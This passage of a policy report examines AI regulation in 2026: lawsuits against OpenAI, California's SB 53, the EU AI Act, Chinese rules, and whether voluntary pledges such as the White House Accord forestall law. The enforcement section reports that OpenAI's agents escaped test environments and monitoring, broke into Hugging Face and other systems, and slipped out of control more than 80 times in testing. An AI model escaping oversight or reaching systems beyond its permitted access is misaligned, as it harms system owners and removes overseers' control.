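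### Enforcement so far

The lawsuits that followed rely heavily on laws much older than SB 53. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's laws on unfair competition and unauthorised computer access. It wants a court order barring the company from causing further break-ins. Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) that another California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so OpenAI may find it hard to blame its agents. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

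The California Attorney General's Office filed its own suit on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public. It alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. The deception claim resembles what scholars proposed for broken pledges, except that a state is bringing it instead of the FTC.

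The state wants a court order, any profits from the practices it objects to, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties could add up quickly, because California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) that the company pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Both California suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

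Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its claims include deceptive trade practices and negligence, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In September, after the breach, Florida's attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

European enforcement has started more quietly. The European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases that these talks do not resolve. It has acted more forcefully under an older law, the Digital Services Act, opening a formal investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after sexualised images made with xAI's Grok appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

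### How much stronger the law is

A law that enforces a company's own framework can only be as strict as that framework. In an early dispute over SB 53, for example, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking skills (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act by itself over long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

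Under such a law, as under the Seoul commitments, a company can write a vague framework, or weaken it before a release if it publishes the change and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described SB 53 as little more than a duty to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The EU Act is stricter here because the AI Office can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company followed its framework exactly.

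The AI Office may struggle to use that power. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. California is also short of expertise. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that in late 2025 the state's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In August 2026 the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

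Legal power does not guarantee access either. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office complains that the company sent back mostly public information and redacted documents. But during the investigation OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a disclosure that no pledge had produced. The state can now ask a judge to order the company to hand over more, whereas METR and Redwood could only accept the limits OpenAI set.

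Enforcing promises through deception law could also lead companies to promise less. If a developer says nothing about its monitoring, a prosecutor has no false statement to cite. A legal duty to publish a framework limits how much a company can leave out, but the company can still fill the framework with promises that are easy to keep. To prevent that, a law would need minimum standards of its own, as SB 1047 had.

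### Rules and pledges in China

China also combines binding rules with voluntary commitments. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, training data and users' rights. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. These rules mostly cover public-facing services and the content they produce, and exempt models that a company uses only internally. Voluntary commitments deal more with severe frontier risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect them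 from attack and be more open about their safety measures. As with the Seoul commitments, a company that breaks these promises faces no set penalty.

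## Whether pledges delay law and whether companies shape the rules

A company may sign a safety pledge partly to avoid a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) analysed when this benefits firms, using industrial pollution as their case. In their model, citizens can win a law against pollution, but organising and lobbying for it takes time and money. If firms voluntarily clean up enough, citizens no longer find a law worth the effort, and the firms avoid a stricter rule.

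A pledge pays for an AI developer if it costs less than it saves by making a law less likely. Suppose a law would cost the developer $500 million and has a 60% chance of passing, and a $40 million pledge would cut that chance to 40%. On average the pledge saves 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, so the developer comes out $60 million ahead. If the pledge only cut the chance from 10% to 5%, it would save $25 million, which is less than it costs. This suggests that companies will pledge most when a law looks likely. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in the United States, where firms cut their toxic emissions more when conservation groups had more members.

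Forestalling a law this way can leave everyone better off, because the public gets cleaner air without a political fight. But that depends on lasting, measurable improvements. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework once the threat of a law has passed, and outsiders struggle to tell whether it followed the old one.

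### Pledges as a trial run for law

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, sees pledges more favourably, as a way for companies to try out practices that law later adopts. Safety frameworks are the best test of this view. Companies had been publishing them since 2023, and in 2025 both the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 drew on them. By then legislators had real examples to read, and companies with a framework had less reason to oppose a duty to publish one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, pointing out that several leading developers already did much of what the bill required.

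The companies had also said they expected regulation to follow. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In June 2026, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counted the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for federal rules.

This history supports Wildeford's view of the form that laws take. It is less encouraging about their strength, because SB 53 kept the pledges' main weakness, which is that each company decides what its framework contains. Without the pledges, California might have written its own minimum standards, as it tried to do in SB 1047, or it might have passed nothing.

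### The White House Accord and Senator Warner's bill

Both theories met a test on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
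- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise of an outside assessment goes further than the Seoul commitments, but none of the four layers specifies when a company must hold back a model. The Accord also does not define who counts as independent. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such audits, warned in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. A company could, for instance, hire the firm that helped design its controls and exclude the largest risks from the audit.

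The Accord sets no penalty and names no enforcer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon choose someone to oversee the agreement. The SI Force has since set the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, which is one of the promises.

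On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some of this compulsory. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

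Some of this already existed in voluntary form. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order let companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill would have lengthened that period and made submission mandatory, which is roughly the path from pledge to law that Wildeford describes.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The failed request is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

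### Did the Accord stop the bill?

The talks on a bipartisan bill were in trouble before the Accord. On 11 September, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators disagreed about how far to go. Early on 29 September, before the executives met Trump, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, both said the committee would not act before the November election.

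Cruz also had objections that did not depend on the Accord. He told the Senate that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard also had to deal with the growing number of state laws. The next day he blocked a bill unrelated to the Accord, a fellow Republican's proposal to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) recounts.

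There is better evidence that the Accord helped politicians who already opposed a law justify their position. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting without promising legislation and instead praised the companies' "statement of principles." David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball called the Accord a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose.

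The Accord's timing also fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, which would predict a pledge at that point. Earlier that month, after a series of AI security incidents, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their own bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history would put self-regulation ahead of profit.

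Some signatories, however, also wanted a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the Accord "a start", and its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry leaders asking for rules while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to regulate. A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, so the detailed legislation it supports is better evidence of what it wants.

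### Britain, the EU and California

Britain looks like the clearest case of delay. In July 2024, weeks after the UK government helped secure the Seoul commitments, the Labour Party won an election on a manifesto promising "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

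Pledges may have made the UK's delay in regulating AI easier to defend, but ministers had other reasons for it. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) reported that they feared a bill might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They might have waited for that reason even if no company had pledged anything.

Pledges don't reliably stop a legislature that is determined to pass a law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the European Union have developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, in place of binding rules. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the AI Act includes them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after the Seoul summit and SB 53 a year after that.

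Pledges might still weaken the laws that pass. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, and it largely requires companies to do what they had already promised. But Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, a reason that had little to do with pledges.

### The charge that companies write weak rules

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or regulators to serve the companies instead of the public. Some AI ethics scholars think companies keep the rules weak, while many open-source developers and investors think the largest companies want strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

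Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, made an early version of the complaint about weak rules in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), arguing that technology companies had funded and promoted voluntary ethics principles to avoid legal limits on their products. Evidence for the same charge against frontier developers would include draft rules that became weaker after companies objected, or officials who had only the companies to advise them.

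TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that the draft law just approved by EU lawmakers did not treat them that way. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them described companies influencing which issues policymakers take up, and ten described influence over academic research. The experts' views are informed opinions and do not measure how much any law changed.

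The usual reply is that regulators need the companies' knowledge, and that a company can lobby without getting its way. The EU Code partly supports the second point, since its final text kept much of the outside testing that companies had objected to. The Accord is easier to criticise because its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, with no public body in charge of the result.

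### The charge that large developers shut out rivals

Strict rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a start-up earning $50 million, but only 0.01% at a company earning $50 billion. Rules can also be especially hard on open-weight developers, because they cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

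The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), warning that sincere safety campaigners would help large companies form a cartel. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of the same. These critics have commercial interests too. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, and Meta was then the leading American developer of open-weight models.

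The best evidence for their charge is Altman's 2023 request that the US Senate create an agency to license the most capable models. Licensing is a familiar way to keep competitors out of a market. But Altman also said that the rules should not burden start-ups or open-source projects, and later laws, including SB 53, have exempted most small developers. An amendment to SB 1047 also limited its shutdown rule to model copies under the developer's control.

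The large developers' later conduct makes it hard to believe that they planned to win by strict regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the toughest of the American bills. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After getting most of them, it said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The American evidence supports the complaint about weak rules more than the complaint about strict ones. The complaint about strict rules could become more serious if lawmakers lower the size thresholds or require costly audits of all developers. Desai favours more rigorous audits but warns against making them too expensive for smaller firms.

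### What the developers want in 2026

The heads of the leading companies now ask for more government involvement than they did a year or two ago, though they differ on how much power officials should have. Amodei goes furthest, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. However, the wait would fall mainly on the companies in the lead, so it would be unlikely to protect them unless it also slowed rivals that were about to catch up.

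A bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress was more cautious. After Politico published it in October, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Amodei may have changed his mind by November, or the bill may have been what Anthropic thought Congress would accept. Either way, the difference between the two texts is a reason to judge companies by the bills they draft as well as the essays they publish.

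Altman has changed his position more than once. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint again gives the federal government a larger role. In it, the company argues that decisions about frontier AI belong to democratic processes, and that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no company can match. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI published the blueprint in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

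Hassabis has emphasised international bodies more. In 2025 he suggested a joint research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a monitor similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He and Altman both supported Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown.

In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. It later signed the EU Code, but Meta refused to. Meta joined the Seoul commitments and the Accord, and in 2025 it set up political funds to support state candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Of the large American developers, Meta has distinguished most sharply between its own promises and duties imposed by others.

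### The fight over state laws

Much of the industry's lobbying concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Companies complain that they may have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This worry is reasonable, but preemption without a strong federal standard would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Combined with a voluntary accord, preemption could remove existing laws such as SB 53, which would be a much larger effect than delaying new ones.

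Congress has so far resisted overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's 2026 proposal to Congress would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

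AI companies, executives and investors have funded both sides of the dispute. In 2025, Andreessen's venture firm and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the Accord for his company, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer a single national framework to state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that backs stronger safeguards. Yet Anthropic's own leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

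### Scientists, campaigners and sceptics of regulation

Some groups outside the companies want much stricter measures than any developer has proposed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the Trump administration for mandatory off-switches, a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion, and strict antitrust enforcement against AI companies. The last demand is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety campaigners serve the largest developers.

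The institute's aims have also grown. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 it organised a statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A treaty would address the worry that a national law only moves dangerous work abroad, but it would need the United States and China to accept checks on each other's companies.

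Supporters of light regulation see the Accord as progress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepted that it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected that approach and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.
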